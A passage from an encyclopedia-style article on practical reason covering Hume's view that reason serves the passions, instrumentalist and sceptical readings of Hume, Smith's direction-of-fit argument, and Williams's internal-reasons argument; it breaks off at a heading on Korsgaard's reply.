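# Relative and absolute rationality: whether reason can recommend action without goals or preferences

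## What does it mean for a choice to be rational, and relative to what?

A central dispute in the philosophy of practical reason, which studies how people should decide what to do, is whether reason can guide only the choice of means or also the choice of goals. Almost nobody contests the dispute's starting point, that what a person has reason to do depends at least sometimes on that person's psychology. Mark Schroeder illustrates this in *The Humean Theory of Reasons* (2007) with a party where there will be dancing. Ronnie likes to dance, so it makes sense for him to go. Bradley hates being anywhere near dancing, so it would be foolish for him to go.

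The *relative rationality* of a choice depends only on how well it serves the agent's own goals, given what the agent believes. (An agent is someone who acts.) By that standard, it is rational for Ronnie to go to the party and for Bradley to stay at home. The *absolute rationality* of a choice depends on standards that apply to the agent whatever the agent's goals are. Suppose Ronnie passes a drowning stranger on the way to the party, but he cares nothing for strangers and wants only to dance. Walking on may be relatively rational, but someone who believes in absolute standards can still call it contrary to reason.

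A believer in absolute rationality can agree that Ronnie should go dancing and Bradley should stay in, because one possible absolute standard is that everyone has reason to spend an evening in a way they will enjoy. Differences of taste therefore don't settle the dispute, which is about whether anything counts for or against a choice apart from what the agent wants.

The relative view is named after the Scottish philosopher David Hume (1711–1776), and the best-known defender of the absolute view is Immanuel Kant (1724–1804). Economists and other social scientists often define rationality in terms of desires, a practice Derek Parfit notes and argues against in *Rationality and Reasons* (2001). The choice of standard matters in practice, because an observer who uses the relative standard can call a smoker or a gambler irrational only after finding out what that person wants.

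### Ends, desires and reasons

An *end* is what a person aims at, and an *ultimate end* is one they want for its own sake. Ronnie may want to leave work early to catch a bus, and want to catch the bus to get to a party where he can dance, but he wants to dance for its own sake. A means to an end is anything that helps bring it about, even if it doesn't cause it. Examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) include playing one measure of a sonata, which is part of playing the sonata, and registering for a conference, which is a precondition for attending it.

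Philosophers use *desire* broadly, for any state that inclines a person towards an outcome, including wishes, cares, loyalties and projects. A father who sits up all night with a sick child acts on a desire in this sense, even if he longs to sleep. A *preference* is an attitude that favours one option or outcome over another. Bradley may dislike both dancing and housework and still prefer the housework.

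A *normative reason* is a fact that counts in favour of an act or attitude, and a *motivating reason* is the consideration for which a person acted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a finance minister who taxes sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity is a normative reason to introduce it, and if the minister acts on that ground, it is also her motivating reason. If she acts because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks, that is her motivating reason, but it does not help justify the tax.

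Normative reasons can conflict. The fact that a joke is funny is a reason to tell it, but the fact that it will embarrass someone is a reason not to. What a person *ought* to do depends on the balance of these reasons, so she can have a reason to do something she ought not to do. Parfit doubted that anyone could define a normative reason in more basic terms, because "counts in favour of" just means "is a reason for".

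### Coherence and reasons

People who ask whether a choice is rational may want to know whether the chooser's beliefs, intentions and acts fit together, or they may want to know what the chooser has reason to do. The second question is the one people usually ask when they deliberate or give advice.

A *coherence requirement* governs how a person's attitudes fit together, rather than any single attitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) gives the example of a woman who intends to shop for groceries today and believes that she must get on her bike now to do so, but does not intend to get on her bike. She violates the most familiar coherence requirement, the *instrumental principle*, which requires people to take the means they believe necessary to their ends or give up the ends. She can fix this by getting on the bike or dropping the plan to shop. We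 can see the fault without knowing whether she needs groceries. But to judge whether she has good reason to go to medical school, we would need to know something about her chances there, the cost, and whether she would enjoy being a doctor.

Many philosophers now call coherence *structural* rationality and responsiveness to reasons *substantive* rationality. (Stephen Darwall, who did much to separate them, used "relative rationality" in 1983 for coherence requirements, a narrower sense than serving one's goals.) This distinction is disputed. Fogal and Worsnip (2021), in *Which Reasons?*, argue that coherence cannot be the same thing as responding to reasons of any kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason*, other philosophers think that people who respond correctly to their reasons are coherent as a side effect, and that reason does not separately require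 coherence.

Even those who doubt the separation have to deal with cases in which what is rational seems to differ from what the agent has reason to do. Parfit imagines a guest who falsely believes that the hotel is on fire. It may be rational for the guest to jump into the canal, but the guest has no reason to. If the canal is frozen and the guest has failed to notice, there is even a reason not to jump. Conversely, suppose a dangerous treatment would save a patient's life, but the patient does not know this. Taking the treatment would be irrational, yet it is what the patient has most reason to do. Parfit's explanation is that facts provide reasons, while the rationality of an act depends on the agent's beliefs.

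More information would correct the guest's mistake, but it would not help in a second example, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A madman wants above all to set off a nuclear war, knows that pressing a certain button is the only way to do it, and intends to press it. His intention fits his desire and his true belief about the button, so it is not obviously incoherent. He ought to press the button if all reasons come from desires, but presumably ought not to if they come from what is worth achieving.

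The hotel example need not divide the two camps. A philosopher who traces all reasons to desires, but judges what would satisfy them by the actual facts, can agree with Parfit that a guest who wants to stay alive has no reason to jump. The disagreement appears only in cases like the madman's, where the goal is terrible but no belief is false. Parfit did not confine the word "rational" to coherence. He held that once people know the relevant facts, what is most rational for them is also what they have most reason to do, which implies that the madman would be irrational too.

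The relative standard is still not easy to meet. Suppose a man wants health more than anything but, out of habit, comes to intend to smoke, and lights a cigarette because he cannot smoke otherwise. Lighting it fits his intention but conflicts with what he most wants, so an observer who considers all his goals can fault him without appealing to any standard outside them.

### Hypothetical and categorical imperatives

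Kant gave the contrast between relative and absolute demands its classic form in *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785). He defined an imperative as the formula of a command of reason, containing an "ought". A *hypothetical imperative* commands an act as a means to something else that the agent wills. A modern example is "If you intend to go to law school, take the LSAT" (the American admission test). The command does not bind anyone who gives up on law school. Kant saw that these imperatives don't depend on the worth of the end. A physician's instructions for a cure and a poisoner's for a certain death are equally good as means.

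A *categorical imperative* is a command of reason that does not depend on any end the agent happens to have. Kant's example is the ban on deceitful promises. He pointed out that the wording of a command does not show whether it is categorical or hypothetical. "Do not make a lying promise" might be short for "do not make one, in case people find out and stop trusting you", which is hypothetical and does not apply to a liar whom nobody will catch. The command is categorical only if it forbids the lie as evil in itself. Kant also thought that no one can tell from people's behavior whether they obey any such command, because a secret fear of disgrace may motivate even the most honest act.

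An imperative that depends on an end is hypothetical even if everyone has that end. Kant believed that all human beings want to be happy, but he still classed advice about how to become happy as hypothetical.

A hypothetical imperative applies to a person only if they will the end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* explains that willing an end, in Kant's sense, means actively choosing it or committing oneself to it. Merely wanting it is not enough, since a person can coherently want a BMW without intending to take the kind of job that would pay for one.

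The philosopher Philippa Foot pointed out in 1972 that a rule can apply to people whatever their ends and still give them no reason to comply. For example, the etiquette rule "Do not eat with your fingers" applies to a diner who despises good manners, but it is doubtful that he has any reason to obey it. A categorical imperative in Kant's sense must both apply to the agent and give the agent a reason to comply, regardless of the agent's ends.

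### What "Humean" can mean

The label "Humean" causes a good deal of confusion, because philosophers attach it to at least four separate claims:

- No one acts without a desire.
- All reasons for action come from the agent's desires.
- Means-end coherence is the only requirement that reason places on action.
- No single preference can be irrational.

A person can hold one of these without the others. The claim that no one acts without a desire is about psychology. Sinhababu, in *A treatise of humean nature*, defends a strong form of it, on which action requires a desire, a belief about means, and no other mental state. Someone could accept all of that and still think that Ronnie has a reason to save the drowning stranger, though that reason would not motivate Ronnie. The claim about reasons follows from the psychological claim only with the further premise that a reason for a person must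 be able to motivate that person.

Schroeder believes that desires explain all reasons, but he thinks the usual argument for this, which starts from motivation, is poor. He argues for a broader thesis, that every reason depends on the same kind of psychological state as Ronnie's does, and his argument does not rely on any theory of what moves people to act. Tilley, in *'Humean' Rationality, Morality, and Reasons for Action* (1988), defends an instrumental view of practical reason but denies that it commits him to saying that every reason comes from a desire, or that every action is partly caused by one.

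A philosopher who traces all reasons to desires can deny that means-end coherence is the only requirement of rationality. It also seems incoherent to intend two things while believing that doing one will prevent the other, or to refuse to intend what one believes one ought to intend. A person can do either without failing to take the means to an end.

A separate Humean claim concerns preferences. John Broome's *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) defines a Humean as someone who believes that no preference can be irrational, and distinguishes two sorts. An extreme Humean adds nothing to this. A moderate Humean adds that some sets of preferences are irrational together, for instance preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. The extreme Humean recognises no requirements on preference and the moderate recognises several, so neither holds that means-end coherence is the only requirement. Schroeder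 thinks there is an excellent case that Hume himself did not hold the Humean theory of reasons.

It is clearer to sort philosophers by where they think reasons come from. *Desire-based theories* trace all normative reasons for action to the agent's present desires, or to what would move the agent after learning the relevant facts and deliberating. *Value-based theories* trace reasons to what is worth achieving or respecting, whether or not the agent desires it. Parfit, who held such a theory, granted that people usually have some reason to get what they want, because it is usually worth having or getting it would please them. *Kantians* hold that reason requires people both to take the means to their ends and to obey the moral law, and many argue that anyone who wills anything is already committed to these principles. *Sceptics about practical reason* deny that any desire, intention or act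 can be contrary to reason, even a refusal to take the obvious means to one's own ends. Several scholars have concluded that Hume was one of them.

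## What did Hume say reason can and cannot do?

Some scholars read Hume as a sceptic rather than as the founder of the relative view, because his arguments seem to prove more than that view needs. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume attacks the idea that reason and passion compete for control of a person and that people are virtuous only so far as reason prevails. His "passions" include emotions, feelings and desires. He argues that reason alone can never move anyone to act, and that it can never oppose a passion in directing the will.

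### Why reason alone moves no one

Hume begins with the premise that there are only two kinds of reasoning. *Demonstrative* reasoning compares ideas, as in mathematics. *Probable* reasoning works out from experience what causes what.

Demonstrative reasoning affects what people do only by informing their beliefs about causes and effects. Hume's example is a merchant who adds up his accounts with someone to learn what single payment will have the same effect as paying every item separately.

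Hume argues that probable reasoning, though more closely connected to action, does not motivate us by itself either. When people expect pleasure or pain from something, they feel drawn to it or averse to it, and the feeling spreads to whatever they believe will cause or prevent it. Someone who dreads toothache may come to want a dental appointment. They learn by reasoning that a dentist can prevent toothache, but the impulse to go comes from the dread. As evidence, Hume points out that if we are indifferent to two things, we don't care whether one causes the other.

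His second claim, that reason cannot oppose a passion, follows from the first. Hume argues that only a contrary impulse can hold back an impulse. If reason could produce a contrary impulse, that impulse would lead to action whenever nothing opposed it, and Hume thinks he has shown that reason cannot produce actions. He concludes that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

People seem to resist temptation by reasoning, and Hume needs to explain this. He says that some desires are so calm that we barely feel them and mistake them for reason. His examples include benevolence, the love of life, kindness to children and a general appetite for good. He says that what we call strength of mind is the prevalence of calm passions over violent ones.

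Hume applies this result to ethics in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a later section of the *Treatise*. Moral opinions influence conduct, since people often refrain from an act because they think it is unjust. Reason alone has no such influence, so moral rules cannot be conclusions of reason.

Hume also sets two conditions for anyone who believes that eternal standards of right and wrong bind every rational being. First, they must identify the relation that makes an act wrong, and it must not also hold between innocent things. Hume argues that a sapling that outgrows and kills its parent oak has the same relation to the oak as a murderous child has to a parent. Second, they must prove that this relation would influence every rational mind. Hume thinks no one can prove this, because we learn only from experience what influences what.

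The second condition directly challenges absolute rationality. But Hume himself writes that it is one thing to know virtue and another to conform the will to it. A defender of absolute standards could agree and say that a standard may apply to people it fails to move. Modern Humeans have taken up the question of whether a reason must be able to motivate the person who has it.

### Why passions cannot be true or false

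Hume also has an argument that does not depend on impulses. A belief represents something, as a copy represents its original, and is true if it matches and false if it does not. A passion is an "original existence" and is not a copy of anything. Hume says that when he is angry, his anger no more refers to another object than his being thirsty, or sick, or more than five feet tall. Something can contradict reason only by misrepresenting, and a passion represents nothing, so it cannot contradict reason. Hume later extends the argument to volitions and actions.

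The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* explains how this argument differs from the first. Reason can assess opinions, and we give up those we find to be false. Passions and actions have no content that reason could assess this way, so reason cannot produce or prevent them by approving or contradicting them.

Hume's comparison of anger with height is hard to accept. People are usually angry with someone about something that person did, and the anger seems misplaced if the person didn't do it. Millgram (1995), in *Was Hume a Humean?*, asks why a mental state couldn't both respond to how the world is and guide action, as emotions seem to do. He also thinks Hume's first argument begs the question, because anyone who believes in practical reasoning will say that it is a third kind of reasoning, which Hume left off his list.

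Millgram suspects that Hume accepted these premises because of his theory of how thoughts get their content. For Hume, an idea is something like a mental picture that represents what it resembles and comes from. Believing in a golden mountain and merely imagining one involve the same picture, but the belief is more vivid. Nothing in the picture could mark it as a belief, because writing "belief" across the top of a mental landscape would only give you a picture of a different landscape, with writing in the sky. Vividness therefore has to distinguish belief, memory and imagination, and because it varies only in degree, it cannot also distinguish wanting a golden mountain from believing in one. If Millgram is right, a philosopher who rejects the picture theory needs another reason to deny that desires represent anything.

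### The scratched finger and the two exceptions

Hume holds that no passion can contradict reason, so he accepts that no preference can either, however monstrous or foolish. In his view, a man who would let the whole world perish to avoid a scratch on his finger does not go against reason. Neither does a man who chooses his own total ruin to spare a stranger the slightest uneasiness, so Hume is not treating self-interest as the standard of reason.

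Hume's last example is someone who prefers what they acknowledge to be their lesser good. He thinks this is no more mysterious than a one-pound weight lifting a hundred pounds by leverage, since a trivial good can, in the right circumstances, produce a stronger desire than a great one. Here he disagrees with anyone who thinks that rational people must pursue their own greatest good.

Hume does not defend any of these preferences as reasonable. His view is that the understanding "can neither justify nor condemn" them.

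Hume allows two senses in which people may loosely call a passion unreasonable. The passion may rest on a false supposition, as when a man wants a fruit he sees from a distance because he thinks it is delicious, though it tastes foul. Or the person may choose means insufficient for his end, as when the man tries to reach the fruit in a way that cannot work. Hume says that no third kind of error can enter into our reasoning about action.

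Even in these two cases, Hume calls only the belief unreasonable: "even then 'tis not the passion, properly speaking, which is unreasonable". Once the man learns how the fruit tastes, he stops wanting it, so passion and reason never conflict. Hume could likewise say that Parfit's hotel guest may be unreasonable in believing there is a fire, but not in fearing it or jumping. Hume adds that such mistakes are usually innocent. A man who is wrong about a fruit deserves pity rather than blame, and this is one of Hume's reasons for denying that immorality consists in error.

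### Instrumentalist, sceptic or psychologist?

Hume is commonly read as an *instrumentalist*, someone who holds that reason can require people to take the means to their ends but cannot assess the ends themselves. The second exception seems to support this, because it treats choosing ineffective means as a kind of failure. Tasset (2025), in *Humean Rationality*, takes the American philosopher John Rawls as the model of this interpretation, and notes that historians of economics often trace the standard theory of rational choice to that reading of Hume.

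*Hume's Internalism Reconsidered* (Dorsey 2008) discusses another passage that instrumentalists can cite, from Hume's later *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*. If you ask a man why he exercises, he will say he wants to stay healthy. If you ask why he wants health, he will say sickness is painful. If you then ask why he hates pain, he can give no reason. The chain of reasons has to stop somewhere, and it stops at something he wants for its own sake.

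Millgram argues that the instrumentalist reading makes nonsense of the *Treatise*. Hume claims there are two kinds of reasoning and that neither produces practical conclusions. It follows that no reasoning is practical, including reasoning about means. Someone who thought means-end reasoning was an exception could not draw Hume's conclusion.

Hume's image of reason as the slave of the passions also fits the instrumentalist reading badly. For an instrumentalist, a person who wants health and learns that only exercise will secure it is irrational unless they come to want exercise. Reason would then be giving orders to the passions. On Millgram's reading, reason only supplies information and doesn't require the passions to respond to it in any particular way.

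Millgram illustrates this with a man who wants a persimmon. If he learns that the corner shop has no ripe ones, he will probably stop wanting to go there, because human psychology works that way. But if he still wants to go, Hume has no grounds for calling him irrational. The same is true if he knows there is a persimmon on top of the refrigerator, has no competing desire, and still does not want to fetch it.

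Defenders of the instrumentalist reading reply that Hume denies only that reason *alone* can move us, so reasoning that starts from a desire still could. Millgram answers that an instrumentalist treats desires as premises of practical reasoning. Almost all reasoning needs premises, so on this reading Hume would have discovered nothing special about action.

Jean Hampton also defended a sceptical reading in 1995, and Christine Korsgaard reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. In a passage quoted in Sinhababu's *The Humean Theory of Practical Irrationality*, Korsgaard argues that Hume identifies a person's end with what the person wants most, and seems to judge what they want most by what they do. If so, nobody can violate the instrumental principle, because whatever people pursue counts as their end.

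Kieran Setiya and others have resisted the sceptical reading. Dorsey replies by distinguishing reason, which is a faculty, from normative reasons. Hume uses "reason" to mean a faculty for discovering facts, and at one point he equates it with science. Dorsey agrees with Millgram that this faculty is never practical for Hume, but thinks this leaves open whether people have reasons to act.

Dorsey imagines one drinker who prefers Guinness and another who prefers Pabst Blue Ribbon. Neither preference is contrary to reason in Hume's sense, but one of them could still be an error of passion, and this could give the drinker a reason to cultivate better taste. This is consistent with Hume's claim that actions can be "laudable or blameable" even though they cannot be reasonable or unreasonable.

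Dorsey goes further and argues that Hume criticises people's desires from a standpoint independent of what they want. Dorsey thinks this standpoint creates obligations even for Hume's "sensible knave", who is honest except when he can profit by cheating safely. If Dorsey is right, Hume believed in reasons that apply to people whatever their goals, which is close to the absolute view. Unlike Kant, he would deny that these reasons come from the faculty of reason.

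Tasset also finds standards for ends in Hume. He thinks Hume was attacking philosophers who demanded mathematical certainty, and gave probable reasoning a large role in both knowledge and conduct. On this reading, the core of Hume's practical theory is the "judicious spectator", an impartial observer whose approval sets the standard for moral judgement. Tasset concedes that it is hard to settle whether Hume was a radical sceptic or came to distinguish reasonable from unreasonable conduct on grounds other than whether the means suit the ends.

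The spectator is good evidence that Hume thought people could judge ends well or badly, but weaker evidence that he thought they did so by reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Hume thought we become aware of good and evil by feeling approval or disapproval from an unbiased point of view. We use reason to learn the facts, but the judgment we then make is a sentiment. So Tasset makes a stronger case that Hume had standards for ends than that those standards were rational.

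The economist Robert Sugden accepts that Hume never calls actions rational, and does not see this as a gap in Hume's theory. Sugden (2006), in *Hume's Non-Instrumental and Non-Propositional Decision Theory*, reads Hume as explaining how people come to act, without evaluating their choices. On this reading, a desire is a basic psychological urge that lacks the kind of content a statement has, so the rules of consistency that govern statements do not apply to it. Even the moderate Humean's ban on circular preferences would then have no basis in Hume. Sugden (2021) finds in the *Treatise* an account of how people decide that has little in common with modern decision theory and rests more securely on psychological evidence. This interpretation takes Hume literally, but it also means that economists cannot cite him as an authority for their definition of rational choice.

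### The man on the windowsill

John Broome gives an example that challenges Hume's account. A man wants to live and knows that his hotel is burning, but he sits on the windowsill, singing. Suppose he also knows that the stairs are clear. Unlike Parfit's guest, he has no false belief, yet he seems irrational.

Neither of Hume's exceptions applies to him, because his desire to live does not rest on a false supposition and he is not mistaken about how to escape. If every failure of reason is a false judgement, his reason has not failed.

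Hume would at least find the man surprising. On his theory, someone who wants to live and sees that the stairs lead to safety will normally come to want to take them. If the man doesn't, Hume could say that his passion for singing is stronger than his love of life. But suppose the man would gladly give up singing for ever to survive. Hume could still insist that the man must want to sing more than he wants to live, since he sings instead of taking the stairs. Korsgaard objects to this reply, which changes the example instead of explaining it.

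Broome, in *Practical reason: rationality or normativity but not both*, gives the simpler diagnosis that anyone who violates the instrumental principle is to that extent irrational, even if all their beliefs are true. Whether they succeed doesn't affect how rational they are. If the man intended to take the stairs and found the door jammed, he would be no less rational than a guest who got out.

This applies to the man on the windowsill only if he intends to survive, and he might merely want to. Broome's earlier *Can a Humean be moderate?* gives a corresponding rule for preferences. If someone prefers the result of one act to the result of another, and has no preference between the acts in themselves, it is irrational to prefer the second act. The man might enjoy singing for its own sake, so the rule applies to him only if he also finds singing on the windowsill no more attractive in itself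 than walking downstairs.

Broome says in that work that Hume recognised this link between means and ends, but in the later essay he says that Hume denied that practical reasoning exists. The two remarks are compatible, because preferences could be subject to a rule even if no one reasons from one preference to another, but the first fits the instrumentalist reading better and the second fits the sceptical one.

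An instrumentalist can call the man irrational, but a sceptic about practical reason cannot. Hume counted strength of mind as a virtue, so he might say the man has a weak character, but that is different from calling him irrational. The example therefore gives us a reason to reject scepticism about practical reason, whether or not Hume was a sceptic. It does not support absolute rationality, because the man fails by the standard of his own goals. A Humean who added the instrumental principle to Hume's theory could call him irrational and still have no grounds to criticise the man who would let the world perish to save his finger.

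## Must every reason for action start from something the person wants?

Hume's example is someone who would rather let the world perish than have his finger scratched, and on a desire-based theory this person may have no reason to choose otherwise. The traditional argument for such theories has two premises. First, people act only when they have a desire that the act would serve, which is close to Hume's claim that reason alone moves no one. Second, something can be a reason for a person only if it could move that person to act. Together, these premises suggest that someone with no relevant desire has no reason to act.

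Donald Hubin's *What's Special about Humeanism* (1999) describes the link between reasons and motivation as the main attraction of Humean theories. Reasons ought to be the sort of thing that typically moves people, and desires plainly do. Hubin notes that many opponents of Humeanism also want to tie reasons to motivation, so they cannot simply dismiss the argument.

### Does every action need a desire?

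The best-known modern argument for the first step comes from Michael Smith's *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987). It relies on a difference between beliefs and desires that philosophers call *direction of fit*. A belief has to fit the world, while a desire is something the world has to fit. If you believe there is milk in the fridge and find none, you should change the belief. If you want there to be milk in the fridge and find none, nothing is wrong with the desire, and you can go out and buy some.

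Smith uses "motivating reason" for the state of mind that moves a person, rather than for the consideration the person acts on. In that sense of the term, his argument runs:

1. To have a motivating reason is, among other things, to have a goal.
2. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world has to fit.
3. A state that the world has to fit is a desire.
4. So anyone who has a motivating reason has a desire.

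This leaves open whether a single state could be both a belief and a desire. Perhaps a kind woman's belief that a child needs help itself moves her to help. That belief would then also be the desire the argument requires. Humeans usually add that no state can have both directions of fit.

Law (2007), in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, argues that they have not justified this extra premise. Smith defines the two directions by how states behave. A belief tends to disappear when the person perceives that it is false, whereas a desire tends to last and to dispose the person to satisfy it. Law replies with an optical illusion. He draws two parallel lines, measures them to check that they are equal, and adds arrowheads that make them look unequal. His belief that they are equal shows no tendency to disappear. Desires can also fade when people see that they will not get what they want. Law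 cites Amartya Sen's finding that Indian women rated their health higher than men rated theirs, though the women were no healthier. Sen suggests that the women had adapted to knowing they were less likely to get health care.

A Humean could say instead that beliefs *ought* to be given up when there is good evidence against them, and that desires need not be. Law accepts this difference but thinks one state could still be subject to both standards. If someone offers you a vast sum to believe that pixies are marching along the wall, and you manage it, the evidence gives you a reason to drop the belief even though the money gives you a reason to keep it.

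This example shows that two kinds of "ought" can apply to one state, but the pixie belief does not work as a desire, because you have no goal of getting pixies to march along the wall. Law has found a gap in the Humean argument, but he has not produced a belief that also moves people as desires do. His criticism is a weaker objection to the claim that every action involves a desire than to the claim that the desire must be separate from any belief.

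### Desires that come from reasons

Even the stronger claim might not help a desire-based theory of reasons. Philip Pettit replied to Smith in *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987) that Smith's paper missed the central issue between the two sides and did not settle it for the Humeans. Thomas Nagel had already explained in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) why someone could accept that every action involves a desire and still reject the Humean view.

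Nagel agreed that a desire underlies every intentional action, but he distinguished two ways people come to have desires. Some desires, such as hunger, simply come over a person. People arrive at others by deliberating, as when someone finds the fridge empty and so wants to go shopping. Nagel called desires of the second kind *motivated*.

The desire to shop comes from another desire, hunger, but Nagel thought that a desire need not always come from another one. A man who realises that his heel is on someone's gouty toe may come to want to move his foot. If he wants this because he recognises that he is causing pain, the desire results from seeing the reason and so cannot be the source of it. Finding a desire behind every action would therefore do little to show that every reason starts from a desire.

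Humeans can reply that the man already wanted not to hurt people. Smith (1988), in *Reason and Desire*, mentions Donald Davidson's suggestion that we leave background desires like this unstated because we take them for granted. Smith does not think such examples can settle the dispute, because ordinary talk about why people want things is too unsystematic to favour either side.

To answer Nagel, a Humean must also claim that reasoning can change what a person wants only if it starts partly from something the person already wants. Sinhababu (2009) builds this claim into the Humean theory for that purpose. Without it, he says, reason would seem to be the master of the passions and not their slave. Direction of fit cannot establish the claim, because a difference in kind between beliefs and desires does not show that one can never produce the other.

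Nagel's side must also explain what triggers an altruistic act. In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Adrian Piper recommends asking which present mental event Nagel thinks causes the act and, if there is none, why the act occurs when and where it does. In the case of the toe, Nagel could answer that the event is the man noticing where his heel is.

Smith thought Nagel was wrong to say that a belief could *motivate* a desire, because motives contain goals and beliefs do not. But he allowed that a belief might explain a desire without motivating it. If you believe that it is raining, and that the match is off if it rains, you will normally conclude that the match is off. The first two beliefs explain the third, though they are not your motives for holding it. In the same way, believing that you are hurting someone might explain why you want to stop.

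A defender of absolute rationality can grant the Humean even more and say that reason requires certain desires. Smith describes a view on which every fully rational person wants to promote the satisfaction of everyone's desires. The man would then move his foot as a means to something he already wants, as a Humean would expect, but he would be irrational if he did not want it. Smith found little reason to prefer either this view or the view that beliefs can produce desires by themselves. Someone can therefore accept his whole argument about direction of fit and still believe that reason requires people to care about strangers. Any support that motivation gives to a desire-based theory of reasons must come from the second step.

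### Williams and the motivational set

Bernard Williams gave the second step its most influential form in *Internal and external reasons*, first published in 1979. He pointed out that "there is a reason for her to leave" can mean two things. On the *internal* interpretation, the sentence is false if she has no motive that leaving would serve. On the *external* interpretation, it can be true whatever her motives are. Williams thought that such sentences are true only on the internal interpretation.

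He used the term *subjective motivational set* for everything in a person that can motivate them. It includes desires in the everyday sense, but also dispositions to value certain things, patterns of emotional reaction, personal loyalties, and projects the person is committed to. None of these need be selfish. A woman's loyalty to an old friend can give her an internal reason to visit him in hospital, even if she dreads going.

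Not everything in a person's motivational set gives them a reason to act. In Williams's example, a man wants a gin and tonic and believes the bottle in front of him contains gin, but it contains petrol. Williams finds it very odd to say that the man has a reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it. The man's desire to drink what is in the bottle depends on a false belief, and drinking it would not satisfy his desire for gin. So neither desire gives him a reason to drink it, though doing so would be rational given what he believes. People can also have internal reasons they don't know about, because they are ignorant of some fact or of something in their own motivational set.

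In a later formulation of his view, quoted in Sobel's *Explanation, Internalism, and Reasons for Action* (2001), Williams holds that a person has a reason to do something only if they could reach the conclusion to do it "by a sound deliberative route" from the motivations they already have. Sound deliberation corrects mistakes of fact and reasoning, and it can involve much more than finding means to ends. People also deliberate when they work out how to fit two aims into one day, decide which of two conflicting projects matters more to them, or ask what would make an evening entertaining.

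Imagination can also change a person's desires, since someone who vividly pictures getting what they want may stop wanting it or start wanting something new. Williams thought there was no fixed boundary between rational thought and inspiration or conversion, so it is often indeterminate whether a person has a reason, and he welcomed this vagueness. He also said that we can define notions of rationality that go beyond means and ends, but that any such notion would still make the rational act depend at least partly on the person's existing motivations.

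The view has a harsh consequence for people who do not care about what they need. Someone might need medicine but have no interest in being healthy, where this indifference does not come from a false belief and no amount of deliberation would remove it. Williams accepted that this person has no internal reason to take the medicine. He added that we can rarely be sure a case is like this. When we insist that such a person has a reason, we may be thinking that at some level they must want to be well.

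His main example comes from a Henry James story that Benjamin Britten turned into an opera. Owen Wingrave's family insists that he join the army, because all his male ancestors were soldiers and family pride demands it. Owen hates everything about military life, and nothing in his motivational set would lead him, through deliberation, to enlist. His family would not withdraw their claim that he has a reason to enlist if they learned this, so they must mean it in the external sense.

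Owen is a convenient example for Williams, because most readers will agree that family pride gives him no reason to enlist. The same conclusion is harder to accept about Ronnie, who cares nothing for strangers and walks past one who is drowning. If nothing in Ronnie's motivational set could lead him to attempt a rescue, Williams has to say that Ronnie has no reason to attempt one. Williams thought we could still call such a person cruel, selfish or inconsiderate, but not irrational. He regarded talk of external reasons as a "bluff" that makes it seem as though we can call him irrational too.

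### Must a reason be able to explain an action?

Williams argued that Owen's family could not be right. If something is a reason for Owen to enlist, then he could enlist for that reason, and it would help explain why he did. But only something that motivates a person can explain their intentional acts. An external reason is supposed to exist even when Owen has no motivation to enlist, so its existence alone could never explain his enlisting.

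Williams grants that Owen might enlist because he believes he has such a reason, but asks what that belief amounts to. If Owen believed it only because his family's rhetoric carried him away, that would not satisfy a defender of external reasons, who wants Owen to be moved because he is thinking about the matter correctly. So the family's statement must mean, roughly, that if Owen deliberated rationally, he would come to be motivated to enlist, whatever his motivations were at the start. Williams sees no way for this to be true, because Owen has no motivation to deliberate from, and if he had one, the reason would already have been internal.

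Finlay (2009), in *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons*, examines how philosophers have read this argument. He sets out its usual form as follows:

1. A consideration is a reason for a person to act only if believing it could motivate the person to act.
2. It could motivate them only if something in their motivational set makes this possible.
3. If a reason is external, nothing in the person's motivational set makes this possible.
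4. So there are no external reasons.

The word "could" is ambiguous, and so is "motivational set", which gives four versions of the argument. Finlay collects serious objections to each.

| What "could motivate" means | What the motivational set contains | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Would motivate the person if they were ideally rational | Only desires and similar states | It assumes that reason cannot require a new desire |
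| Would motivate the person if they were ideally rational | Any disposition to be moved | It assumes that an ideally rational person could be moved only in ways the actual person is already disposed to be |
| Would motivate the person after sound deliberation | Only desires and similar states | It assumes that beliefs cannot produce motivation by themselves |
| Would motivate the person after sound deliberation | Any disposition to be moved | Its first premise already denies that external reasons exist |

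The first version is the most common, and it begs the question against anyone who believes in absolute standards. A man who does not care about other people's pain may, for that reason, not be fully rational. John McDowell suggested that such a man might come to see his reasons only through something like a conversion, not by reasoning from what he already wants. The third version claims that a belief cannot cause a new motive. Hume himself insisted that people learn what causes what only from experience, so Williams needed evidence for this claim.

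Finlay thinks that all four versions misread Williams, who was explaining what the word "reason" means. On this reading, calling a fact a reason for someone to act means that it explains why they would be motivated to act if they deliberated soundly. The fact that a glass contains gin is a reason to drink from it if it explains why a well-informed person would be motivated to drink. There could be no external reasons, because they would have to explain a person's motivation independently of anything in that person's psychology, which is impossible.

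This is a better argument, but it rests on a definition that many philosophers would reject. Finlay considers the definition the argument's weakest point. Even if reasons are explanations of some kind, they might explain why an act would be good, which is closer to Finlay's own view. Parfit doubted that any such definition was possible.

The definition also depends on what counts as sound deliberation. Williams included correcting mistakes of fact but not becoming prudent or kind, because he thought every rational deliberator wants to be correctly informed. Sobel objects that what deliberators want does not settle what sound deliberation is. Even if all rational people wanted to look at great paintings rather than imitations, it would not follow that people deliberate soundly only in front of great paintings.

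Sobel also poses a dilemma for the demand that reasons be able to explain actions. If a reason need only be able to move the person in some possible circumstances, the demand rules out almost nothing, since even a woman with no interest in counting blades of grass might acquire one through radical brain surgery. If the reason must be able to move her through sound deliberation from her actual motivations, the demand just restates Williams's conclusion. Finlay's reading avoids the dilemma, but only for someone who already accepts the definition.

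### Korsgaard's reply

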